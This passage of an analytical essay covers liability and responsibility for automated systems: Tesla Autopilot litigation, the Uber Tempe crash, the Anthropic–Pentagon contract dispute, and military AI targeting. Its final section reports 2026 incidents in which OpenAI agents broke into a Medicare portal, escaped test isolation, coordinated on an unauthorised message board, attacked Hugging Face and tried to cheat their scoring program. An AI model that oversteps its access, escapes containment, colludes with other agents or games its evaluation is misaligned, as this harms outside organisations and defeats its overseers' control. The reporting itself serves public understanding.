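The Chamber notes that under Bloom's approach, a company only 1 per cent responsible for a $1 million loss could owe $10,000 in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages. That looks excessive. But a driver's recklessness doesn't make the company any less reckless, so it isn't obvious that his share of the fault should reduce its punishment.

Tesla's best argument against any punitive damages probably rests on a 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court in another Autopilot case, *Tesla v. Banner*. That court refused to allow them because Autopilot met industry standards and Tesla had repeatedly warned against misuse. Federal courts usually follow such decisions on questions of state law. But even if Tesla wins on this point, it could still owe compensation for a defective design.

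### Is an instruction enough?

McGee misused Autopilot, because Tesla had told drivers to watch the road and to use Autosteer only on highways. He never read the manual. If a company can predict that some customers will ignore an instruction, giving the instruction probably does not fulfil its duty to the people those customers might hurt.

Safety engineers generally prefer to remove a hazard or, failing that, to put a guard around it, and treat warnings as a last resort. Warnings work only on people who read, remember and obey them. If a system is in two million cars and 99 per cent of drivers obey its warnings, 20,000 drivers still don't.

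Yet no company can prevent all misuse. Florida's courts say that a manufacturer does not insure everybody against every foreseeable accident, and the Chamber notes that people even misuse seat belts. Every carmaker knows that some customers will speed, and few people would call an ordinary car defective for allowing it.

One way to draw the line is to compare the harm that remains after the instruction with the cost of a better design. Suppose that 5 per cent of drivers ignore the instruction, that each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing somebody as a result, and that preventing a death is worth $10 million. The remaining harm per car is

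0.05 × 0.0001 × $10 million = $50.

To use invented figures, a lock that prevents this misuse is worth fitting if it costs $20 a car, including the inconvenience to careful drivers, but not if it costs $200. The instruction may have done a lot of good, perhaps by cutting the share of careless drivers from 50 per cent to 5, but the company would still have a reason to fit the lock if it cost $20.

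Tesla's duty was stronger than that of a carmaker whose customers merely speed, because Autopilot made inattention more tempting, Tesla could see which drivers were inattentive, and some remedies were cheap. For example, Moore suggested disabling Autosteer for a week after three strikeouts, which would have required little more than a software change.

The Chamber calls the verdict an "innovation tax" because Tesla might have avoided liability by selling a car with no driver assistance. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability encourages companies to make safer products (Curley (2026), in *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*). The Chamber is right that juries can judge old designs unfairly in hindsight, and large, unpredictable awards may well discourage some useful inventions. But General Motors had also innovated, while restricting where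 its system worked.

### The regulator, the recall and the name

Tesla had received early warnings about misuse. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the NTSB recommended that six carmakers, including Tesla, restrict Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for and find better ways to detect drivers' inattention. Tesla did not respond, and the NTSB, which investigates accidents, cannot order a recall.

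The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicles, opened an investigation in 2021 and reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. It set aside 489, mostly because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. It sorted the other 467 as follows.

| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid or hit less hard | 211 |
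| The car left the road on a slippery surface | 145 |
| The car left the road after the driver switched off Autosteer by accident | 111 |

In 59 crashes, the hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds. NHTSA also identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse apparently played a part. These counts show that McGee's mistake was common. They are not enough to show that Autopilot is more dangerous than ordinary driving, because that would require knowing how far people drove with it and on what kinds of road.

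In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States, although it did not accept NHTSA's analysis. It updated their software remotely to add warnings and to suspend Autopilot for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Cummings thought this would probably have kept McGee from using Autopilot on the day of the crash. But the recall did not restrict Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened a new investigation after learning of 20 further crashes in updated cars.

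NHTSA also objected to the name, because "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, Tesla commissioned a survey in Germany in which 47 of 675 drivers, or 7 per cent, believed that the car could drive itself. Even a small minority of careless drivers can kill a lot of people. Cummings admitted that she had no study showing that the name confused drivers, but there was one, published two months after the crash. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety surveyed about 2,000 American drivers on five such systems, identified only by name. Some 48 per cent thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel with "Autopilot", compared with no more than 33 per cent for any other name.

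Tesla's publicity made this misuse worse. Two days before the crash, its chief executive, Elon Musk, predicted that within a year or so human intervention would make driving less safe. McGee said that Musk's statements had not influenced his purchase, so the publicity may have mattered less in his case than in others. Bloom dismissed a claim that Tesla had carelessly misrepresented Autopilot, because Florida law requires the people suing to have relied on the false statement themselves. The family of a bystander killed by a driver who believed an advertisement therefore cannot sue on that ground.

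### How long people take to regain control

Automated driving can leave a person responsible for a car he has stopped paying attention to. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton measured how long people take to resume control. In a simulator, 26 drivers let the automation drive on a motorway at 70 miles an hour. It occasionally prompted them to take over, with no emergency and no time limit. They watched the road in one condition and read a magazine in another. The table gives the times, published in 2017, and the distance McGee's car would have covered in that time at 62 miles an hour.

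| Condition | Fastest | Median | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the road | 1.97 s (55 m) | 4.56 s (126 m) | 25.75 s (714 m) |
| Reading | 3.17 s (88 m) | 6.06 s (168 m) | 20.99 s (582 m) |

Reading added a second and a half to the median time drivers took to resume control, but the differences between drivers were much larger. A system that allows only the median time gives half of them too little time.

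Drivers take back control faster in an emergency. A 2019 meta-analysis of 129 studies, by Bo Zhang and colleagues, found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average, with averages in individual conditions ranging from under one second to almost 20. People were slower if they were holding a device or looking at something other than the road, and faster if they had already practised taking over. Times varied more between drivers in conditions where the average was longer, so the slowest drivers are likely to be furthest behind in those conditions.

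Tesla's collision warning could monitor up to 160 metres ahead. If it had sounded at that distance, McGee would have had about four seconds to start braking. That is longer than the average in the meta-analysis, so he would have had a good chance of braking in time, though he might still have reacted too late because his head was down and he had a hand on the floor.

Simulators cannot reproduce the danger of a real road or the months of uneventful driving in which people learn to trust a system too much, and participants usually expect something to happen. Alberto Morando and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology therefore recorded Tesla owners on real roads. In a 2021 paper on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off, they found that drivers had looked at the road less while it was on than after they took over.

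A 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety followed 14 people who together drove more than 12,000 miles with Autopilot. They triggered 3,858 warnings about their attention, or roughly one every three miles. With practice they responded sooner, before the warnings escalated. But a driver can satisfy a warning by nudging the wheel without looking up, so a quick response is weak evidence of attention. The study is also a poor guide to how often people misuse Autopilot, because it followed only 14 volunteers, who knew that researchers were recording them.

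### How people divide the blame

Edmond Awad and colleagues tested how people assign blame when a person and a machine share control of a car. In online surveys published in 2020, they described imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a person or a machine. In some crashes, only one driver made a mistake, for example by swerving into the pedestrian when the other had been on a safe course. In others, the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene.

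When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a person or a machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the person. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might be too lenient towards faulty automation, and that lawmakers rather than courts should set safety standards.

The Miami jury's split of 67 to 33 fits this pattern, but the $200 million in punitive damages does not look lenient. The surveys used short stories that gave no evidence about strikeouts, advertising or what the company knew. They also asked about blaming a machine, whereas the jury judged a company. People may be lenient towards a machine because they find it odd to blame one, but still judge its makers harshly.

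### The safety driver in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at a little over 40 miles an hour. Uber employed Rafaela Vasquez to sit at the wheel and take over if necessary.

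The NTSB found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, when she was roughly 110 metres away. On the braking assumption used for McGee's car, it could have stopped in about 25 metres. But Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians outside crossings. It repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and each time it lost track of where she was heading. When it detected the danger, with 1.2 seconds left, it delayed braking for a second, as Uber had programmed it to do to prevent braking for false alarms. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while its own system was driving, and had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier.

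Vasquez was looking down for most of the last six seconds. Investigators found that her phone had been streaming a television programme, although her lawyers said she had only been listening to it and was checking work messages. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for assessing risks badly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little to counter the boredom of watching a machine that usually works.

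In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Uber reached a settlement with members of Herzberg's family, but Vasquez was the only person convicted.

The engineers who chose the one-second delay and the managers who removed the second operator contributed at least as much as she did. Their responsibility is harder to assign because their decisions were spread over months and several people, which is known as the problem of many hands, whereas a camera in the car had filmed her.

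### What drivers owe

The natural objection to Elish is that people who accept a task owe it their attention. Vasquez took a paid job whose main purpose was to watch the road, and McGee admitted that he was in charge of his car. Both had a working brake pedal and much more control than the crews of the 737 MAX, who faced a function they barely knew about while several alarms were going off. It would be insulting to treat an adult who searches for a phone at 62 miles an hour as a mere component of Tesla's system. Drivers might also take less care if they thought the manufacturer would bear the blame.

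I think this objection is a convincing reason to blame McGee and Vasquez, but it does much less to excuse the companies. Nobody can watch a reliable machine closely for hours. In experiments published in 1948, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for two hours and report occasional double jumps. Within the first half hour, they began to miss more of the jumps. A company that gives people this task should plan for their lapses, as Uber could have done by keeping two operators in each car.

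A driver who knows that his attention wanders can also reasonably be expected to switch the system off. McGee had 23 reminders that he was not paying enough attention, and they count against him for the same reason they count against Tesla.

### The European rules

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive deals with foreseeable misuse more explicitly than Florida law does. It applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while cars sold before that date remain under the 1985 rules. It covers software as well as physical goods, except free and open-source software supplied outside a business. A manufacturer can also be liable for a defect it introduces later through an update.

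Courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when deciding whether it is defective. According to the directive's preamble, this includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as when a machine's user loses concentration. Also according to the preamble, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Tesla could still argue that McGee's conduct was unreasonable because he did more than lose concentration.

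A bystander would be much better off under the directive in one respect, because a third party's share of the fault does not reduce what the manufacturer of a defective product owes the victim. On the Miami jury's figures, Tesla would owe the full $129 million instead of $42.57 million, and would have to try to recover the difference from McGee. But European courts usually award far less for pain and suffering, and the directive does not provide for punitive damages.

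A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. Showing that competitors' cars had the same weakness would not be enough. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and may presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. This matters for automated cars because the manufacturer often holds the only full record of what the car detected.

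Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company, but national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

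## AI companies and military customers, 2018–2026

A company that sells AI to an army has one very large customer, unlike Tesla, which sold Autopilot to many people it didn't know. The company can therefore ask how the army intends to use the product and negotiate over those uses.

In 2018 Google had a contract to help the Pentagon's Project Maven analyse video from surveillance drones. Google said its software only flagged images for people to review. But software that picks out vehicles and people in a video can also help someone decide what to bomb, and about 4,000 employees protested, as The Conversation's *Anthropic–Pentagon Dispute* recounts. They wrote in a letter that Google "should not be in the business of war". The company chose not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Other contractors continued the project. In early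 2025 Google dropped its pledge. It now promises human oversight and respect for international law, but does not rule out weapons.

### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, since 2024. Anthropic and the department later had a dispute over the terms of use. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts.

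Anthropic's terms let the department use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons select and attack targets without human involvement. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see directly how the department used the model.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

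Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because he would be treating Anthropic as a danger in the first case and as essential in the second.

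Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation. He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that the department quickly signed an agreement with OpenAI, which accepted "any lawful use". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the agreement also included principles against domestic mass surveillance and for human responsibility over the use of force, and that the department already reflected these in law and policy. If so, the companies differed mainly over who would settle doubtful cases. OpenAI was willing to rely on the law as the government applied it, while Anthropic wanted its own limits.

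### What the supplier knows

Amodei told the department that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He said he based this on the company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and was not second-guessing the department about military operations. His claim was narrower than David Parnas's about missile defence because it concerned the present limits of one product, which the company was well placed to judge, having trained and tested Claude. A supplier who expects a weapon to kill the wrong people has a good reason not to provide it, even if the law allows it.

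The surveillance exception rests less on engineering. Anthropic warned that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, but it also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that "existing law was not written to address". If an analyst needs ten minutes to combine one person's public posts, purchases and movements into a profile, profiling 250 million adults would take about 21,000 analysts a full year. Until recently, no law was needed to prevent this because it required so much labor, but a program could do the work with hardly any analysts.

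The argument is plausible, but AI companies have no special authority to decide what surveillance law should say, so on this point Anthropic had to rely more on its freedom to decline. Refusing to take part does not stop the government from changing the law or hiring another company, and Amodei offered to help the department replace Claude.

Schwarz (2026), in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI*, points out more generally that not everything lawful is ethical. The law can also change during a contract. A supplier who agrees to "any lawful use" therefore agrees to uses that nobody has yet proposed.

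### Why the government objected

If Congress allows a military use of software and a supplier's contract prohibits it, the supplier gains a say in national defence, even though nobody elected it and voters cannot remove its chief executive as they can a president. The difficulty grows with the number of suppliers, since a commander whose equipment contains software from 20 companies might have to check 20 sets of conditions before acting.

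The conditions can also be vague. Some warships have guns that fire automatically at incoming threats because a person would be too slow. If such a gun fired at a piloted aircraft, it would be unclear whether this counted as the "lethal autonomous warfare" that the contract prohibited, and nobody could ask the supplier during the attack. The department also feared that people might die if an AI model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a company selling the military something vital and keeping control over lawful uses of it.

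In February the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in the uses that Anthropic feared: mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, and autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", as Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports. His statement weakens both sides' positions. If the department had no such plans, Anthropic's exceptions would have restricted it little, and if mass surveillance was already illegal, "any lawful use" did not permit it. But Parnell did not say that autonomous weapons were illegal, and no American law bans them, so that exception would have added a restriction.

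The government's argument gives it a good reason not to buy a product with conditions attached, but much less reason to force a company to sell. Jacob Bronowski's argument that the nation should decide what scientists disclose had the same limit.

### The court rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had designated it under two laws. Judge Rita Lin heard one case in California, and a three-judge panel of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit heard the other.

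| | California | Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Risk covered by the law | An "adversary" may compromise a system | "Any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Must the supplier have a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted, according to the court | To punish Anthropic for its criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
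| Result | Lin struck down the designation | The court upheld the designation by two votes to one |

The courts can both be right about the supplier's motive because the laws are worded differently. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court distinguished Lin's reasoning without rejecting it. But the rulings conflict over why the government acted.

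Lin had strong evidence for her view. The department's only justification for its three actions was a four-page memo, written after two of them. The department had also continued to negotiate with Anthropic, telling it that "we are very close here". By the time of the ruling, the government had abandoned its main argument, that Anthropic could access Claude after delivering it, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model.

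The appeals court relied on evidence that Claude had refused requests from some researchers at one government agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The agency had been using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. The court also reasoned that Anthropic's training could limit what Claude would do even without further action by the company, which is true of every supplier's model. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, would have required a malicious motive.

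At the May hearing, one judge in the majority called the technology "a fundamental black box" and another worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Their remarks support both the department's distrust of its supplier and Anthropic's claim that the model was not ready to control weapons.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, but Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* While the request is pending, the department can keep Anthropic's products out of its contracts, but Lin's order still blocks the broader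 ban.

The rulings do not settle whether Anthropic was right to refuse. Lin said in March that the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*, and her final ruling left it free to do so. The department has a better case for controlling what its contractors use, since a contractor who builds Claude into a military product might pass on Anthropic's restrictions. That does not justify barring contractors from using Claude for work that doesn't go into a military product, such as an army caterer writing menus.

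### When another supplier steps in

Hegseth's remark about other vendors was a no-difference argument, and OpenAI's agreement soon seemed to confirm it. With several capable suppliers, one refusal will rarely stop a project. Suppose that five companies could do the work and that each has a 50 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. One company's refusal is decisive only if the other four also refuse, and the probability of that is

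0.5⁴ ≈ 0.06.

If each company has a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the probability that all four refuse rises to 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Refusing is therefore much more likely to stop a project when most of the industry shares the objection.

Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists a brief that employees of OpenAI and Google filed in a personal capacity to support Anthropic. Google's staff had changed their company's policy in 2018, although the change did not last. The designation puts pressure on companies in the opposite direction. Anthropic told the court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, and other companies will have noticed.

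The department did not treat the suppliers as fully interchangeable. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", his officials kept negotiating after the designation, and by August the government was discussing the use of Anthropic's newer model, Mythos. The refusal therefore deprived the department of something it valued, even though OpenAI was available.

It is much less clear that the refusal made anyone safer. If language models are too unreliable to control weapons, a rival's model probably is too. The main benefit was publicity, because the refusal started a national argument about a contract term that few people would have read. Norbert Wiener's letter to the car workers' union had a similar purpose.

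Refusing military work can still matter when another company is likely to do it, but a company that refuses should not claim to have prevented the work.

### Degrees of complicity

A supplier that takes part may share responsibility for what its customer does. In *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), the philosophers Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree. They start from how bad the main wrong is and consider how much the accomplice contributed, what the accomplice knew and how freely he acted. Sharing the wrongdoer's purpose makes complicity worse. A contribution can count even if the wrong would have happened without it, provided that it might have been essential. A company may therefore be less complicit if another supplier would have replaced it, but it is still complicit.

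Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity is sometimes justified. Aid workers may feed refugees in a camp run by killers, knowing that the killers will take some of the food, because the refugees would otherwise starve. Similarly, a company might reasonably supply an army that defends its country even if it expects the army to commit some wrongs.

A company with a direct contract knows its customer and the general purpose of the work. Its contribution may be large, and it usually wants the customer to succeed, although it may oppose particular uses. Anthropic's two exceptions did not free it from responsibility for the uses it permitted. If the department used Claude's analysis to plan a wrongful strike that Anthropic could have foreseen, the company would bear some responsibility. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, which limits what it knew, but it had agreed to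 supply the model on those terms.

### The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three people near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* identifies them as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48. The drone contained a Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia makes for robots and other machines that process images.

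According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, which draws on a *New York Times* investigation, Russian operators sent the drone towards a petrol station, and its onboard software selected the exact point to hit. Developers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. Earlier Russian drones had required a pilot to confirm the target, as Antena 3's *Minicomputere fabricate de Nvidia alimentează dronele cu inteligență artificială ale Moscovei* explains, but this one did not.

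The drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way to its target, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The deaths show the danger of sending such a weapon into a city, where even a flying error can kill. Because the drone never reached its target, they are not evidence that the software mistook a person for a propane tank.

Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules recovered from the Russian drones were its own. The claim that no person chose the final target comes from Ukrainian investigators, who represent one side in the war. But they had physical evidence. The drones emitted no radio signals, and the recovered modules held unencrypted code listing the types of object to attack.

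The people who wrote the targeting software were far more involved than Nvidia. The table compares both with a company that supplies a general AI model under a direct contract.

| Supplier | How essential is the contribution? | What does the supplier know? | Does it share the purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company under direct contract | Often important, but a rival may replace it | Who the customer is and roughly what it wants, but not every use | Partly |
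| Writers of the drone's targeting software | The drone could not select a target without it | Which objects the drone will attack | Yes, at least in destroying those objects |
| Nvidia | The drone needed a computer, but perhaps not this one | That some of its modules reach Russian weapons, but not through which buyers | No |

If attacking a petrol station in a city was wrong, the people who wrote the software were closer to partners in the wrong than to accomplices. They may not have wanted to kill anyone sheltering nearby, but they could easily foresee such deaths. The same work would deserve a different judgement if the software targeted only isolated military fuel depots. Ukraine has tested its own autonomous drones against Russian forces, and an engineer who thinks Ukraine is fighting a just war will see work on them as a contribution to defence.

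Nvidia said that its modules are for students, developers and start-ups, that it does not sell them in Russia, and that it cannot track them after sale. This is a good defence against the charge that it shares the blame for the three deaths, similar to that of a company whose phones end up in roadside bombs. But in June 2025, a year before the strike, Ukrainian investigators had reported a Jetson in a Russian attack drone, and they have now linked the module to four families of Russian weapons. By July 2026 Nvidia could no longer say that this use was unexpected.

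What follows from this knowledge is mainly a forward-looking duty to make diversion harder at a reasonable cost. Suppose that one module in 1,000 ends up in a weapon, and that checking buyers and resellers would cost $2 a module and stop one diversion in ten. Each diversion stopped would cost

$2 × 1,000 × 10 = $20,000.

In an invented example where preventing a death is worth $10 million, the checks are worthwhile if at least one in 500 of the stopped modules would otherwise have caused a death. If weapon makers could switch to another computer half the time, the checks would have to stop deadlier weapons to be worth the money. Checks can also focus on known routes. The Insider cites Ukrainian authorities as saying that about 60 per cent of the foreign components in Russian weapons arrive through China.

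### Twenty seconds per target

Armies often respond to concerns about automation by saying that a person approves every attack. How reassuring this is depends on what that person has time to do before approving each one.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 and the website Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into Lavender, a system that Israel had used in Gaza. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him anonymously that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. They said the army had checked a sample and found that about 10 per cent were errors. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before approving a bombing, mostly to confirm that the target was a man. He said he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

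The Israeli army denied this, saying it did not use AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The sources' anonymity makes their account hard to check, and the army has an interest in denying it. But even if Lavender is a database, the sources' claim about time could still be true, because an analyst can approve a database entry in 20 seconds.

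If the officers' account is right, approval did very little to improve accuracy. In the table's example, a system lists 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and five of those 100 are women. The table assumes that reviewers never reject a correct entry. Its figures are invented, except for the 20 seconds and the 10 per cent.

| Review | Total time | Mistakes removed | Share of approved names that are wrong |
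|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 10.0% |
| 20 seconds each, to check that the target is a man | 5.6 hours | 5 | 9.5% |
| 10 minutes each, to check the main evidence | 167 hours | 50 | 5.3% |
| 2 hours each, to check independent sources | 2,000 hours | 90 | 1.1% |

Even a brief check might catch an obvious fault, such as a list that suddenly contains hundreds of women. It also puts a name on the record, so somebody appears responsible. But an officer who cannot examine the evidence has little control over whether the decision is correct. He risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for the people who designed the system and set the pace. He still shares some responsibility, since he knows how little he has checked and could object.

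Parnas worried about the time limit on the American missile shield, which would have had to respond within a missile's flight time. In Gaza, a strike on a man asleep at home could often have waited until the next night. According to Abraham's sources, much of the time pressure came from commanders who wanted more targets. People chose the pace, so they are responsible for its effect on the checks.

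The makers of such a system can often predict how little time analysts will have to check each name. If the system produces 500 names a day and the customer has ten analysts working eight hours each, they have less than ten minutes per name on average. A supplier serious about human oversight could limit the number of names to what the analysts can properly examine.

During its war with Iran in 2026, the US military confirmed that it was using "advanced AI tools" but gave a similar assurance that people made the final decisions, according to Fox News. The public cannot judge that assurance without knowing how long those people had to decide and what evidence they saw.

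### The rules in late 2026

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade. In 2023 they gave a group of government experts until 2026 to work out the elements of an agreement. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The expert group met again in Geneva in March 2026, and Human Rights Watch urged its members to support a draft treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate others. No treaty specifically on autonomous weapons is in force, and the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

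A 2023 Defense Department directive says that autonomous weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require a "human in the loop" who approves each target. Human Rights Watch, an advocacy group, reads Hegseth's January 2026 memo as "apparently" removing even the requirement for human judgment, though a strategy memo does not normally cancel a directive. The directive's wording also leaves open how much human involvement is enough. Even the attack on the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia had some, since people chose the target and launched the drone.

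Companies therefore make many decisions that no treaty or law governs. In *Industry responsibility in developing military AI*, a piece for the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, Khotcholava (2026) argues that companies' design choices shape military AI long before anyone deploys it, and that countries need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour. Common standards would also reduce the replacement problem. If every supplier had to limit a targeting system to the number of names that analysts could examine, an army could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers.

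## OpenAI's agents on outside systems, 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, often over many steps, broke into other organisations' computers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this, and the company traced the break-ins to them only afterwards. A company that sells AI to an army can say that the army chooses the targets, but OpenAI had no customer to share the responsibility with because it was training and testing the agents itself.

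### The Medicare portal

On 18 June (19 June in Australia), an OpenAI agent was researching spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in parliament, the agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and turned to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It got into a Services Australia portal that publishes Medicare statistics. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

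The agent read parts of the portal's program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor".

OpenAI discovered the breach when it searched old training and test runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. On 10 September, OpenAI emailed Services Australia's address for public tip-offs. Staff there saw the message a day and a half later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The office of the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, did not hear of the breach until 19 September, and he told the public on 24 September.

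### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well several models could attack software, to decide what safeguards they needed. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they communicated with each other and got online. Between 11 and 13 July they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran their own code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data.

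OpenAI published its incident report on 26 August and summarised it in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On the same day METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of AI, published an independent investigation. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on every task, and then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept the cheating.

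The attack did not improve the agents' scores. According to OpenAI, the agents believed that the scoring program checked how they had found each answer, but OpenAI's version made no such check.

The investigation was independent, but OpenAI chose its scope. Fortune (2026) reports that the company asked for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only, although the trouble had begun in May. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company removed some material from their report. They write in the report's opening, reproduced in beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), that the missing material was not important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. The evidence for the weeks before 7 July comes mainly from OpenAI, but much of it is embarrassing to the company, which makes it easier to believe.

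### Which step took longest

The table uses Australian dates for the Medicare breach.

| Step | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| The agents act | 19 June | 11–13 July |
| OpenAI learns that its agents did it | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 20 July, 9 days after the attack began |
| OpenAI tells the organisation | 10 September, at least 29 days later | By 21 July, within about a day |
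| The public learns of OpenAI's role | 24 September, 14 days later | 21 July |
| First practical response | Services Australia takes the portal offline on 15 September | OpenAI begins stopping the tests on 19 July |

Discovery probably took longest in both cases. It might have taken much longer in the Medicare case, because OpenAI began searching old runs only after the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face itself had noticed the attack and announced it on 16 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk by OpenAI, reports that the company learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so.

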